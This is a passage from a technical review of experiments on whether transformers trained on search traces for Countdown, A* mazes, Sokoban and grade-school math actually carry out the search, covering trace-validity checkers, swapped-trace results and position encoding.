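where k runs over the twelve strategies and pₖ is the prediction that strategy k alone would make. At the start, p(k) is spread over all twelve. The first few lines narrow it down quickly, because a depth-first search moves into its first child as soon as it has created it, while a breadth-first search with b = 5 creates five children before it moves anywhere. From then on, the best prediction is to continue with the strategy that fits. A model that sampled from these predictions would in effect pick a strategy at random and stick to it.

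The architecture doesn't rule this out. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026), a theoretical paper, also treats a search strategy as a probability distribution over the next state. It proves that an idealised transformer can match that distribution exactly for the strategies studied. The proof uses simplified attention and allows arbitrary functions inside each layer, so it shows that such a network could represent these strategies but leaves open whether training would find them.

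A model that switched between solvers from problem to problem, copying one exactly each time, would get moderate overlap scores. If a model follows one solver exactly on a fraction p of the problems, and its traces on the rest overlap with that solver's by an average of o, its score against that solver is p + (1 − p)o. With o = 0.4, a value chosen only for illustration, a score of 0.57 against depth-first search with the sum heuristic means p = 0.28. The model would then follow that solver on 28% of the problems, and could still be copying other solvers exactly on the rest.

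Noise must account for part of the mismatch, since two arithmetic errors per trace create states that no solver would visit. Noise may also affect the strategies unequally. In an experiment from *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), the same four-layer transformer learned to write out the nodes of small trees, in breadth-first order in one run and depth-first order in another, and depth-first order took considerably longer to learn. The paper attributes this to the check that each order requires. Before a depth-first search backtracks, it must check whether it has visited all the children of the current parent, and that information is scattered through the trace. If the same holds in Countdown, errors would lower the overlap with depth-first search most, yet the Stream of Search model's overlap is highest with depth-first search. However, the Countdown traces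 make the check easier by numbering the nodes and repeating the current state.

The best available control for noise is a model trained on one strategy only. Qin and colleagues trained a model on traces of depth-first search alone, and it behaved much like that search. It tended to run into more dead ends before finding the solution on the same problems where depth-first search did. When Qin and colleagues allowed the model and the search the same number of mistakes, both also solved largely the same problems, as measured by the Jaccard index (the number of problems both solve, divided by the number that at least one solves). Their model trained only on solutions solved a clearly different set.

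So a transformer much smaller than the Stream of Search model can follow depth-first search closely enough to share its successes and failures. This makes it less likely that noise alone explains the low overlap in Stream of Search. The comparison isn't conclusive, because counts of dead ends and lists of solved problems are coarser measures than overlap in the states visited. A depth-first model could match the search it was trained on by both measures and still have a state overlap well below 1. Judging whether 0.57 is low would require measuring the state overlap of a model trained on depth-first traces alone.

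### What accuracy adds

Accuracy helps to show whether the model switches strategies to suit the puzzle or regardless of it. The twelve solvers fail on different puzzles, so a model that picked the right strategy for each puzzle should beat their average. Before any training that rewards correct answers, the Stream of Search model scores slightly below that average. A model that chose strategies without regard to the puzzle and made occasional mistakes would score about the same. A model that chose well but made arithmetic errors could too, but only if the errors nearly cancelled the gain from choosing well.

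Qin and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on 32 breadth-first and depth-first strategies. It beat their depth-first model and scored close to what perfect execution of the mixed strategies would give. Enlarging the depth-first model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't improve its performance on Countdown, which they attribute to the limits of the search it was copying. Neither model showed signs of combining the searches in its training data into a better one.

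Zhang and colleagues' results are less consistent with this account. They trained 54 transformers on Countdown: 18 on breadth-first traces, 18 on depth-first traces and 18 on an equal mixture. On average across the models and three test sets, the breadth-first models solved 46.5% of the problems, the depth-first models 51.5% and the mixture models 51.6%. If the mixture models had used each style half the time and executed it as well as the specialised models did, they would have solved about 49%.

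One possible reason is that the mixture models mostly search depth-first. Zhang and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so a slight preference at the first point where the two styles differ becomes a fixed choice, even if the model has learned that both styles are equally common. The models might also use the style that suits the puzzle, or learn better arithmetic from more varied traces. Zhang and colleagues describe a mixture-trained model as alternating between the two styles, but the accuracy figures are equally compatible with a model that nearly always uses one.

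The experiment's design is another reason to be cautious about a gap of two or three points. Each configuration had one training run, many of the test problems came from the training data, and the models could write at most 512 tokens, which may cut off a wide breadth-first search before it reaches the answer.

The Stream of Search model seems most likely to be switching between solvers from problem to problem, with some noise. Next-token training rewards this behavior, and it fits both the middling overlap and the accuracy near the solvers' average. Averages over thousands of problems can't confirm it, but comparing each trace with the solver that matches it best could. A switching model would closely match some solver on nearly every problem, though not always the same one, while a blending model would have no close match on most problems.

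The rate of backtracking is another way to check whether a model switches between the two kinds of search or blends them. Zhang and colleagues define this rate as the share of moves between successive nodes in a trace that go back up the tree. It averages 0.18 in their depth-first traces and 0.05 in their breadth-first ones. The rates in the model's own traces should cluster around these two values if it switches and fall between them if it blends.

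An experimenter could also give the model the first few lines of a depth-first trace, let it continue, and then do the same with a breadth-first trace for the same puzzle. A model that continued each trace with the same kind of search would have learned both, whichever one it uses more often when given only the prompt.

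## Does the model carry out the search correctly, and does this hold on harder or unfamiliar problems?

To measure trace validity, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that keeps its own copy of the frontier and the closed set. The program applies each `create` and `close` operation in the trace to these sets, and marks the trace invalid if it can't apply one. A trace is valid if it gets as far as closing the goal without an error. They grade the plan separately, so they can measure how often a correct plan comes with a valid trace.

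### What the checker counts as an error

The 2026 version of the paper names seven kinds of error. The examples below use the 3×3 maze from the first section, with its start at (0,2), goal at (1,0) and walls at (1,2) and (2,0).

| Error | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | A row isn't a complete `create` or `close` with two coordinates and two costs | `close 0 1 c1` |
| Wall exploration | The model creates a cell that the prompt lists as a wall | `create 1 2 c1 c2` |
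| Invalid neighbour | The model creates a cell that isn't next to the last closed one | Creating (2,1) straight after closing (0,1) |
| Not in open list | The model closes a cell that isn't on the frontier | Closing (1,1) before creating it |
| Already closed | The model closes a cell twice | Closing (0,1) again |
| Goal not reached | The trace ends before the model closes the goal | Stopping after row 7 of the nine-row trace |
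| Trace–plan mismatch | The trace passes, but the plan doesn't agree with it | A plan through (1,1), which the nine-row trace never closes |

The checker first looks for malformed rows. If it finds one anywhere in the trace, it records a parsing error and stops. Otherwise it records only the earliest error, because one illegal step tends to make later steps illegal too.

The 2026 list of errors has no test for the rule that distinguishes A* from other searches. The 2025 version of the paper included one, "not lowest f-value", for closing a state while another state on the frontier has a lower f-value. In the 2026 breakdown, the seven kinds of error and the error-free traces add up to exactly 100%, so no trace is counted as breaking this rule first. Conceivably none did, but it is far more likely that the checker no longer tests the rule.

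Without that test, the depth-first search from the first section passes the 2026 list, even though it visits the dead end at (2,1) and (2,2) before the goal. When it closes (2,1), which has f = 5, the frontier also holds (0,0) and the goal, both with f = 3, and A* would have to close one of those first. The trace therefore fails the 2025 list at `close 2 1`. So "valid" in the 2026 results means a legal graph search that reaches the goal, whatever order it visits the cells in.

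Neither list counts an omitted neighbour or a wrong cost as an error, either. If a model skips row 6 of the nine-row trace, it never creates (1,1), and the remaining eight rows still pass every test, including the one for the lowest f-value. A model that had learned to ignore side branches and go straight to the goal would pass with no errors. The checker can therefore detect a model that copies only the form of a trace, but it can't distinguish A* from a shorter search that the model learned instead.

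The standard for plans is lenient too. A plan counts as correct if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal, even if a shorter plan exists. This makes little difference in mazes with a single route between any two cells, but in mazes with loops, a plan that takes a detour still counts as correct.

### Results by maze type

For their main experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks of about 380 million parameters from random weights, using the architecture of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. The mazes are all 30×30 and come from five generators. Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search produce mazes without loops. Wilson's samples uniformly from all such mazes, Kruskal's tends to produce short dead ends, and depth-first search tends to produce long corridors. The other two generators allow loops and produce more cave-like mazes.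 The "drunkard's walk" starts from solid wall and carves out cells at random, and the fifth generator scatters walls at random, as Lehnert and colleagues did for Searchformer.

The model trained on 500,000 Wilson mazes found a correct plan for 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of those plans came with a valid trace. It found no correct plans for the cave-like mazes. The error breakdown allows a rough estimate for the other two loop-free types, Kruskal and depth-first mazes. Its percentages fit a pool of 5,000 responses, 1,000 for each generator, of which 42.6% (2,130) had no error. About 780 of those were for Wilson mazes and presumably almost none were for cave-like mazes. That leaves about 1,350 error-free responses to the 2,000 Kruskal and depth-first mazes, or about two thirds.

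The next table adds two other models. The first number in each cell is the share of mazes with a correct plan, and the second is the share of those plans with a valid trace. The left-hand model comes from the 2025 version of the paper, with the stricter list of errors.

| Test mazes | Trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes | Trained on 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 50.1% / 95.2% | 40.8% / 89.0% |
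| Kruskal | 49.7% / 96.2% | 44.6% / 93.0% |
| Depth-first | 30.8% / 82.1% | 19.9% / 85.4% |
| Drunkard's walk | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.1% / 85.2% |
| Searchformer-style | 0% / 0% | 56.2% / 81.1% |

The left-hand column suggests that the missing test matters little on loop-free mazes. If the 2025 checker applied every test on its list, 95% of the correct plans for Wilson mazes had traces that always closed a state with the lowest f-value. That is good evidence that the model follows A*'s ordering on mazes like those it trained on, at least when its plan is correct.

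Both models trained on Wilson mazes, which have no loops, fail on mazes with loops, whereas the model trained on mazes with loops handles all five types. When A* expands a cell in a loop-free maze, every free neighbour except the one it came from is new. In a maze with loops, a neighbour may already be on the frontier or in the closed set, so the algorithm has to check. Training only on Wilson mazes doesn't require a model to learn that check.

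This would explain the asymmetry, but the error counts don't confirm it. A model that failed to check should sometimes close a cell twice, and that was the first error in only two of the Wilson-trained model's 5,000 responses. Parsing errors may hide other cases, since they take precedence and affect more than a third of the responses.

Results also vary a lot between training runs. In the 2025 version, a model with the same architecture, trained on 500,000 Wilson mazes for 200,000 steps, solved only 31.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 79.0% of those solutions had valid traces. The 2026 model trained for 250,000 steps and solved 79.9%. A second run of the Searchformer-style model, started from different random weights, solved 64.9% of new mazes of the type it was trained on, almost nine points more than the first run. The validity figures reported for this second run are nearly always slightly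 below its accuracy (validity is 58.9% here), which suggests that they are percentages of all problems, not of correct plans. If so, about 91% of its correct plans on that maze type had valid traces, compared with 81% in the first run.

Valmeekam and colleagues also ran their checker on Lehnert and colleagues' original models for 30×30 mazes, with five runs of 6,400 responses each. Across model sizes from 15 to 175 million parameters, they found a significant number of correct plans with invalid traces. Fewer than 1% of the examples in the original dataset had incorrect traces, so the models are unlikely to have learned this from it.

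The older models may have followed A* more faithfully than the newer ones. Lehnert and colleagues' 175M model, trained on 100,000 mazes, matched the whole output of A* on 70.2% of 30×30 mazes. The newer Searchformer-style model trained on five times as many mazes and faced a more lenient test, yet it got both the trace and the plan right on only 45.6% (56.2% × 81.1%). The comparison is loose because the experiments differ in architecture and training, but it suggests that many of the newer model's failures reflect how well that particular network learned rather than a limit on what trace training can teach.

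Results from a larger, pretrained network support the same conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* traces written as English sentences. In a separate run, they fine-tuned it on the plans alone.

| Test mazes | Solution-only, correct plans | Trace-trained, correct plans | Trace-trained, valid traces among correct plans |
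|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 33.7% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2% | 6.0% | 6.6% |

The trace-trained model produced a valid search trace with every correct plan on all three loop-free maze types, including two it never trained on. Training on traces also seems to help with generalisation, since this model beat the solution-only model by 21 points on depth-first mazes. That advantage disappeared on the drunkard's-walk mazes. The trace-trained model still solved half of them, but two thirds of its correct plans came with an invalid trace, so most of its successes there didn't depend on a sound search. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results preliminary and note that Qwen3's earlier training may have included maze problems. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3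 solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes.

Results were much worse on Sokoban. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their smaller networks on 50,000 puzzles and tested them on puzzles with plans longer than the training average. The model trained on correct traces solved 1.1% of them, never with a valid trace, while the solution-only model solved 18.1%. A row of a Sokoban trace has more than twice as many tokens as a row of a maze trace, and the searches can be very long. Unlike a solution-only model, a model trained on traces has to write all of this before the plan, so it has many chances to make a mistake first.

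### How the traces fail

The error breakdown shows which parts of the procedure the two models trained on 500,000 mazes tend to get wrong. Each figure is a share of all responses, apparently pooled over the five maze types.

| First recorded error | Wilson-trained | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | 35.76% | 31.12% |
| Not in open list | 10.24% | 18.00% |
| Trace–plan mismatch | 8.24% | 6.72% |
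| Wall exploration | 2.98% | 3.34% |
| Goal not reached | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Already closed | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| Invalid neighbour | 0.00% | 0.08% |
| No error | 42.60% | 39.72% |

The models make few mistakes in local steps. They almost never create a cell that isn't adjacent to the last closed one, and only occasionally create a cell that is a wall. They much more often close a cell that isn't on the frontier, because avoiding this error requires keeping track of what they have created over hundreds of rows. This fits the guess in the first section that a model could handle `create` rows exactly and `close` rows less reliably.

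The most common failure is a malformed row, which is surprising if these models have mainly learned the form of a trace. But this category could include anything from a single missing token in an otherwise sound search to a trace that has degenerated into nonsense. If a trace is classified by a malformed row near the end, an illegal step near the beginning can also go unrecorded.

Mismatches between trace and plan are harder to reconcile with the procedure hypothesis. In these cases, the model carries out a legal search, closes the goal, and then writes a plan that doesn't match the search. This happens after 16% of the Wilson-trained model's legal searches (8.24 out of 50.84) and 14% of the Searchformer-style model's. The trace doesn't record which cell led to which, so the model has to reconstruct the route from the coordinates and costs. It may reconstruct the route incorrectly, or it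 may not use the trace for the plan at all.

### Style without mechanism, or small errors that add up?

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested how trace validity changes with search length, using a separate model trained on 50,000 examples. On problems with searches as long as those in training, the model found correct plans for 67.8%, and 87.9% of those plans came with valid traces. On two sets of problems with longer searches, it found correct plans for 35.0% and 16.2%, and 61.7% and 51.8% of those plans, respectively, came with valid traces. The researchers think the model has learned the style of the algorithm but not its mechanism. Similarly, a 2026 study found that fine-tuned models working on ciphers copied the form of an elimination step but got only 16–57% of its verdicts right.

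A critic could reply that the A* model has learned a mostly sound procedure and that its occasional errors accumulate. If it makes an error on any given row with probability ε, independently of the other rows, then a trace of n rows is free of errors with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn).

| Errors per row | 100 rows | 300 rows | 900 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 41% |
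| 1 in 380 | 77% | 45% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | 0.01% |

The Searchformer-style model gets both the trace and the plan right 45.6% of the time. At about 300 rows per trace, that corresponds to roughly one error in 380 rows, or 99.7% accuracy per row. "Style without mechanism" seems an odd description of a model that makes legal moves this reliably, since many of them require tracking which cells it has created.

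The length test can be read the same way. Multiplying accuracy by validity gives the share of problems on which both plan and trace were right: 59.6% in range, and 21.6% and 8.4% for the two sets of longer searches. A constant error rate per step would produce these numbers if the longer searches were about three and nearly five times as long as those in range.

Accumulated errors should, however, only make correct plans rarer. If the plan depended on every row of the trace, nearly all the remaining correct plans would still have valid traces, but only half do on the problems with the longest searches. Correct plans with invalid traces make up 8.2% of the problems in range, 13.4% of those with longer searches and 7.8% of those with the longest. Between the first group and the last, correct plans with valid traces became seven times rarer, while those with invalid traces hardly declined.

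Many errors in the traces may be harmless. A* explores side branches that never become part of the plan, and an illegal step in one of them doesn't affect the route to the goal. Longer searches contain more of these branches, so their correct plans would more often come with flawed traces. Researchers could test this by locating the first error in each trace that ends in a correct plan. If these errors are mostly in side branches, the plan may still come from the search, but if they are often on the route itself, the model must have another way of finding it.

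The failure on cave-like mazes is harder to explain by accumulated errors. If error-free searches usually lead to correct plans, a model that finds no correct plan in 1,000 mazes with traces of about 300 rows must make an error at least once every 43 rows or so. On Wilson mazes, the same model gets both trace and plan right 78% of the time. Even if those traces averaged only 100 rows, that would be one error every 400 rows. So the error rate must be much higher on cave-like mazes, which wouldn't happen if the model had learned A* in general. Most plausibly, it learned a search procedure that is fairly reliable on mazes without loops but doesn't carry over to cave-like ones.

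### When the network's design is at fault

Models can also fail on long searches because of how the network represents the trace, even if they have learned to search correctly. Zhang and colleagues' 54 Countdown transformers help to partly separate this cause from flaws in the learned search. The transformers differ in the kind of search in their training data, how they encode position, and the balance between their depth (the number of layers) and width (the size of the vectors that each layer works on).

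Attention, the operation by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens, compares a vector q from the current token with a vector k from each earlier one. Absolute position encoding adds to every token a vector for its place in the sequence, so the comparison depends on where both tokens stand. Rotary position encoding instead rotates q and k by angles proportional to their positions a and b. If R stands for these rotations, the score is

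(R_a q) · (R_b k) = q · (R_(b−a) k),

which depends only on the distance between the two tokens. This matters for search traces because the same few steps can occur at token 200 in one trace and at token 2,000 in another, depending on how many dead ends came first.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by adding 16 or 64 to every position index while leaving the puzzles, the weights and the text of the trace unchanged. In a large network with absolute encoding, this changed 25.7% and 28.3% of the predictions about where to search next. When the network continued its own traces with the shifted indices, its success rate fell from 52.7% to about 13%. In a small network with rotary encoding, none of 94,278 predictions changed. The formula for rotary encoding guarantees that result, so it is better evidence that the implementation is correct than of what the network learned. The drop in the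 large network shows that a model that searches competently at familiar positions can look as if it never learned to search when the positions are unfamiliar.

Under normal conditions the difference is smaller. Rotary encoding did better in 71 of 81 matched comparisons, and its average advantage grew from 0.6 points in the small networks to 3.3 in the large ones. The difference was clearest in the largest networks, with 12 wide layers, trained on a mixture of breadth-first and depth-first traces. They solved 54.25% of problems with rotary encoding and 42.15% with absolute encoding.

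Greater depth helped mostly by offsetting a weakness of absolute encoding. With absolute encoding, the deep networks beat wide ones of equal size in all 18 comparisons at medium and large scale, by up to 11 points. With rotary encoding, the gap at large scale shrank to less than one point. Doubling the width at a fixed depth also changed the best score on the depth-first test set by less than one point.

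These scores probably level off for another reason. The searches the networks learned from reached the target on only 46–49% of the problems within the networks' 512-token output limit. Most of the networks already did better than that, so they had little to gain from more or wider layers.

This also means that the experiment hardly tests Zhang and colleagues' theory about depth. They derive a lower bound on the error rate, which is the largest of three terms:

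- C₁/√m − ε, where m is the network's width;
- C₂ · P(tree depth > αL) − ε, where L is the number of layers and α a constant that depends on the task;
- (error rate on the training distribution) − K · W − 2ε, where W measures how far the test searches differ from the training searches and K how sharply the error can change with that difference.

Here ε is the part of the error that their twelve summary statistics of a search fail to capture. The proofs rest on substantial assumptions. For the first term, they assume that no network of width m can approximate the ideal error function at a rate faster than 1/√m. For the second, they assume that a network with L layers can't handle search trees deeper than αL, and the bound then follows almost directly. They prove that shifting the positions almost always changes the attention scores under absolute encoding and leaves them unchanged under rotary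 encoding, but they assume that a changed score at a critical step makes the whole search go wrong.

All 54 networks fall below the accuracy ceiling that the depth term suggests, but Zhang and colleagues fitted the ceiling to those same networks, so this isn't a successful prediction. A proper test would need trees of very different depths. Countdown's trees are shallow, since a game with four numbers ends after three operations, and the problems in all three test sets come from the same distribution.

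Position encoding can't explain the drop in Valmeekam and colleagues' length test, because the Qwen2.5 architecture already uses rotary encoding. Rotary encoding helps a model handle the same steps when they appear later in a trace, but a longer search can also require the model to attend to earlier steps at distances absent from its training data.

### Longer and deeper searches when the frontier is supplied

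*Transformers in the Dark* reports more encouraging results. Alongside its theory, it includes experiments on small transformers trained to imitate tree searches. The model can't see the whole problem. Each time it visits a node, the environment reveals that node's children and a noisy estimate of how good the leaves below it are. The model then picks the next node from those revealed but not yet visited, and it has 50 steps to find the leaf with the highest reward.

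The reference strategies fall into two groups. Leaf-based strategies choose directly from the frontier. One picks at random, and another picks a child of the node with the best estimate, much as A* picks the state with the lowest f-value. Path-based strategies start again from the root at every step and walk down the tree until they reach an unvisited node. At each fork, the best known of them, UCT, takes the child with the highest value of

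average reward + c · √(log(2 × visits to the parent) / visits to the child),

which favours branches that have paid off but still gives neglected ones a chance.

The transformers have eight layers and rotary position encoding. For each strategy, the training and validation data came from 20,000 traces on 200 problems, either binary trees of depth 6 or 4×4 mazes. On new problems of the same kind, the transformers' scores on six measures were mostly closest to those of the strategy they had trained on. The measures included how often they found the best leaf and how quickly.

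The study then tested the transformers on searches of more than 50 steps, deeper trees, fewer rewards, and mazes with fewer walls, which produce larger trees. They kept up with their reference strategies slightly beyond the training range but fell behind further out, and they struggled most with deeper trees. Their limited success beyond the training range is evidence that a transformer can apply a learned rule for choosing the next node in a search longer than any it saw in training.

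However, the task is much easier than writing an A* trace, because the prompt lists the whole frontier at every step, with a number beside each node, and the model only has to write the number of its choice. It can't forget a node or invent one, whereas closing a cell that isn't on the frontier was the most common illegal step in Valmeekam and colleagues' traces. Together, the two sets of results suggest that choosing from a frontier is easier to learn than keeping track of one. The 1,000 test runs in *Transformers in the Dark* also cover only ten different problems, so the error bars may understate how much the scores would change with other problems.

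Matching scores don't guarantee matching decisions, either. *Transformers in the Dark* compares the two step by step, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the reference strategy visits node x next and q(x) is the transformer's probability. The divergence is zero if the two always agree. It was low for the leaf-based strategies and much higher for the path-based ones, even though the transformers matched the scores of both. The traces record only the chosen node and omit the walk down the tree, so the model has to work out the whole walk in one forward pass. Some of the divergence may be harmless, because certain nodes can be visited in either order without affecting the outcome. But for path-based strategies such as UCT, a score that holds up over a longer search doesn't show that the transformer is still following the strategy,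 because it wasn't following it exactly on the shorter ones.

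## Why do models trained on traces from the wrong problem still find answers?

If a model finds its plan by reading the search trace it has written, training it on traces from other mazes should ruin it. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with swapped traces. They took a training set of mazes xᵢ, traces tᵢ and plans yᵢ, shuffled the traces at random, and trained a new network on the result:

(xᵢ, tᵢ, yᵢ) → (xᵢ, t_π(i), yᵢ),

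where π is the permutation that assigns each maze its new trace. A model trained on these examples learns to take in the walls of one maze, write out an A* search of another, and then give the correct plan for the first.

The two training sets contain the same mazes, the same plans and the same traces, so the format and the spread of trace lengths are the same too. Only the pairing differs, but this changes what a model can learn. In the original data, every cell of the plan appears among the `close` rows, with its distance from the start, so a model can assemble most of the plan from the trace without going back to the walls. After the swap, the trace carries no information about the maze. In symbols,

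p(y | x, t) = p(y | x),

so the model has to get the plan from the list of walls.

The models trained this way write searches of other mazes, and the A* checker from the previous section rejects all of their traces. In about 60% of responses, the first error is closing a cell that isn't on the frontier, usually because the search begins at the wrong start cell. In another 31–34%, the first error is exploring a cell that is a wall in the actual maze.

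### Results on mazes

After training on 500,000 Wilson mazes, the swapped-trace model found correct plans for 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for the solution-only model. With 500,000 Searchformer-style training mazes, the swapped-trace model scored 89.1% and the correct-trace model scored 56.2%.

The 3.4-point lead on Wilson mazes means little, because results on these mazes can vary far more than that between training runs, as the previous section showed. The main result to explain on these mazes is the 73-point gap between training with swapped traces and training without traces.

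The lead on Searchformer-style mazes is much better supported, because Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with different initial weights and a different shuffle of the traces. The table lists the share of correct plans for models trained on these mazes.

| Test mazes | Correct traces | Correct, new weights | Swapped traces | Swapped, new weights | Swapped, new shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
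| Wilson | 40.8% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 48.5% | 42.8% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% | 54.9% | 49.6% |
| Depth-first | 19.9% | 20.6% | 29.0% | 30.7% | 28.8% |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1% | 66.3% | 95.4% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 64.9% | 89.1% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

On the two maze types with loops, every swapped-trace run beats every correct-trace run by at least 21 points. On Wilson mazes, the two groups' scores overlap.

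Correct traces may do worse here partly because they are harder to write. Pooled over the five maze types, 31.1% of the responses from the first correct-trace model contain a malformed row, compared with 4.5% for the first swapped-trace model. To write a correct trace, a model has to track the frontier in the maze it was given, and an unfamiliar maze can lead it to write rows unlike any in its training data. A swapped-trace model can write the same sort of trace whatever the maze looks like. Averaged over the five maze types, the swapped-trace model solves 17 percentage points more mazes than the correct-trace model. The 27-point difference in malformed responses could account for that whole gap if most of those responses end without a usable plan. Separately scoring the plans that follow well-formed traces would show whether malformed rows explain the gap.

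Results from the 2025 version fit this account. Models trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes performed about equally on new Wilson mazes, where the swapped-trace model solved 51.6% and the correct-trace model solved 50.1%. On the unfamiliar drunkard's-walk mazes, the swapped-trace model solved 26.0% and the correct-trace model solved 2.5%.

### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with only some of the traces swapped. Accuracy was highest when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and lower in between. The models solved 64.7% of new Wilson mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. The researchers conclude that a consistent relation between trace and problem matters more than a meaningful one.

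This makes sense because a network trained only on correct traces can always rely on them, and one trained only on swapped traces can always ignore them. A network trained on a mixture first has to work out whether each trace belongs to the maze.

But the mixtures also contain fewer examples of each kind. With half the traces swapped, the network has only 25,000 examples for learning to read a plan off a trace and 25,000 for learning to find one without using the trace, which alone could lower its accuracy. Training a model on just 25,000 mazes with correct traces would help to separate the two effects. If it did better than the half-swapped model, the swapped examples would be doing harm, as the consistency account predicts.

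### The gain disappears in a pretrained model

All of these networks started from random weights. As a check, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B on swapped traces. The table shows the result alongside the scores from the previous section.

| Test mazes | Solution-only | Swapped traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
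| Depth-first | 78.2% | 76.6% | 99.3% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 38.1% | 53.4% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2% | 0.7% | 6.0% |

The swapped-trace model improves greatly on the original Qwen3, as Valmeekam and colleagues point out, but fine-tuning on the plans alone achieves the same improvement. That solution-only model is ahead of the swapped-trace model on four of the five maze types, so these results are no evidence that irrelevant traces help. Swapped traces don't help at all on depth-first mazes, where correct traces help most.

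### Derivations instead of searches

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swap on grade-school mathematics. The study isn't fully independent of the maze paper, since the two share two authors. Its problems come from iGSM, a program that generates word problems along with their exact solutions. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22.

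| Step | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| 2 | Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| 3 | Glands per manatee | 21 |
| 4 | Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 16 |
| 5 | Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 14 |

This trace is a derivation, not a search. It contains only the steps needed for the answer, each using earlier results, with no frontier, dead ends or backtracking. A program can still check whether each step uses the right quantities and correct arithmetic.

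Puduppully and colleagues trained 12-layer networks with 124 million parameters from random weights. The training problems had up to 15 operations (the salt marsh problem has five), and the test problems had up to 23. For the shuffled versions, they took the first 10% or 30% of the sentences in each training trace and shuffled their tokens together as a single block, leaving the rest of the trace intact. "Clean" traces are the original, correct ones.

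| Operations | Clean | Swapped | Solution-only | 10% shuffled | 30% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15, average | 100.0% | 81.7% | 87.6% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 7 | 100.0% | 82.3% | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 36.6% | 58.2% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% | 98.5% | 74.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% | 83.9% | 43.5% |
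| 23 | 58.0% | 17.4% | 17.7% | 60.1% | 27.8% |

The swapped-trace model averages 82%, but nearly half the problems in that average need four operations or fewer, and the solution-only model does better. On problems with 15 operations, the swapped-trace model solves 20%, while the clean model solves 98.8%. Beyond the training range, the swapped-trace model scores 16–17%, about the same as always answering 0. That would be right about 15% of the time, because a single zero makes every product that depends on it zero.

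The swapped-trace model's traces look like filler. Puduppully and colleagues print its responses to questions about a shark's bones and the animals in a newt enclosure. Both times it wrote the same three steps about canned peas and canned broth, changing only the variable letters, and found every quantity to be zero. It then answered 11 and 7, both correct. A near-identical trace for every problem is to be expected, because the problem didn't help predict the trace in training, and the researchers always took the most probable next token at test time.

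### Why light shuffling is nearly harmless

Shuffling 10% of the sentences in the training traces does not measurably reduce accuracy, even on problems harder than those in training, although none of the resulting model's traces pass the checker. This setting affects 21% of the tokens because the shuffling always extends to the end of a sentence. The 30% setting affects 29% of the tokens, and accuracy on 15-operation problems drops by 24 points.

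Unlike a swapped trace, a shuffled trace still has names and values from the right problem in its scrambled block. In one response, the model trained with 30% shuffling wrote a scrambled block and then used the correct values B = 13 and K = 22 in the readable steps that followed. It had not defined either letter in a readable sentence. In another response, it took the value 5 from the block when it needed 19. All its later arithmetic was correct, but the mistake carried through to the final answer.

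How much scrambling a model tolerates may depend on how much it can work out without writing intermediate steps. For a problem with 15 operations, 10% shuffling scrambles roughly the first two sentences, and the solution-only model solves two-operation problems perfectly. At 30%, shuffling scrambles about five sentences. The solution-only model still solves 98% of five-operation problems, but the shuffled-trace model also has to get several results right at once and match them to the right letters in the scrambled sentences. When every sentence is shuffled, average accuracy on problems of up to 15 operations falls to 66.6%, well below the score without any trace.

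### Room for hidden computation

A swapped trace could help by giving the network more forward passes before it has to begin the plan. As explained in the first section, passes over irrelevant tokens allow more computation in parallel but not longer chains of dependent steps. According to Puduppully and colleagues' summary of *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), replacing the reasoning with a repeated filler token reduced accuracy only slightly on 3SUM. This task asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, and a network can check many triples at once. Filler didn't seem to replace reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Goyal and colleagues (2024) added a special "pause" token and found gains when they used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

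In the mazes, a swapped trace might be more useful than dots. The prompt lists only walls, while the trace lists free cells, hundreds of them in a long search. The network could use the position of each listed cell to compute something about that cell in the actual maze, such as whether it connects to the goal. Later passes could then look up those results. This is speculation, but it would explain how an irrelevant trace could help.

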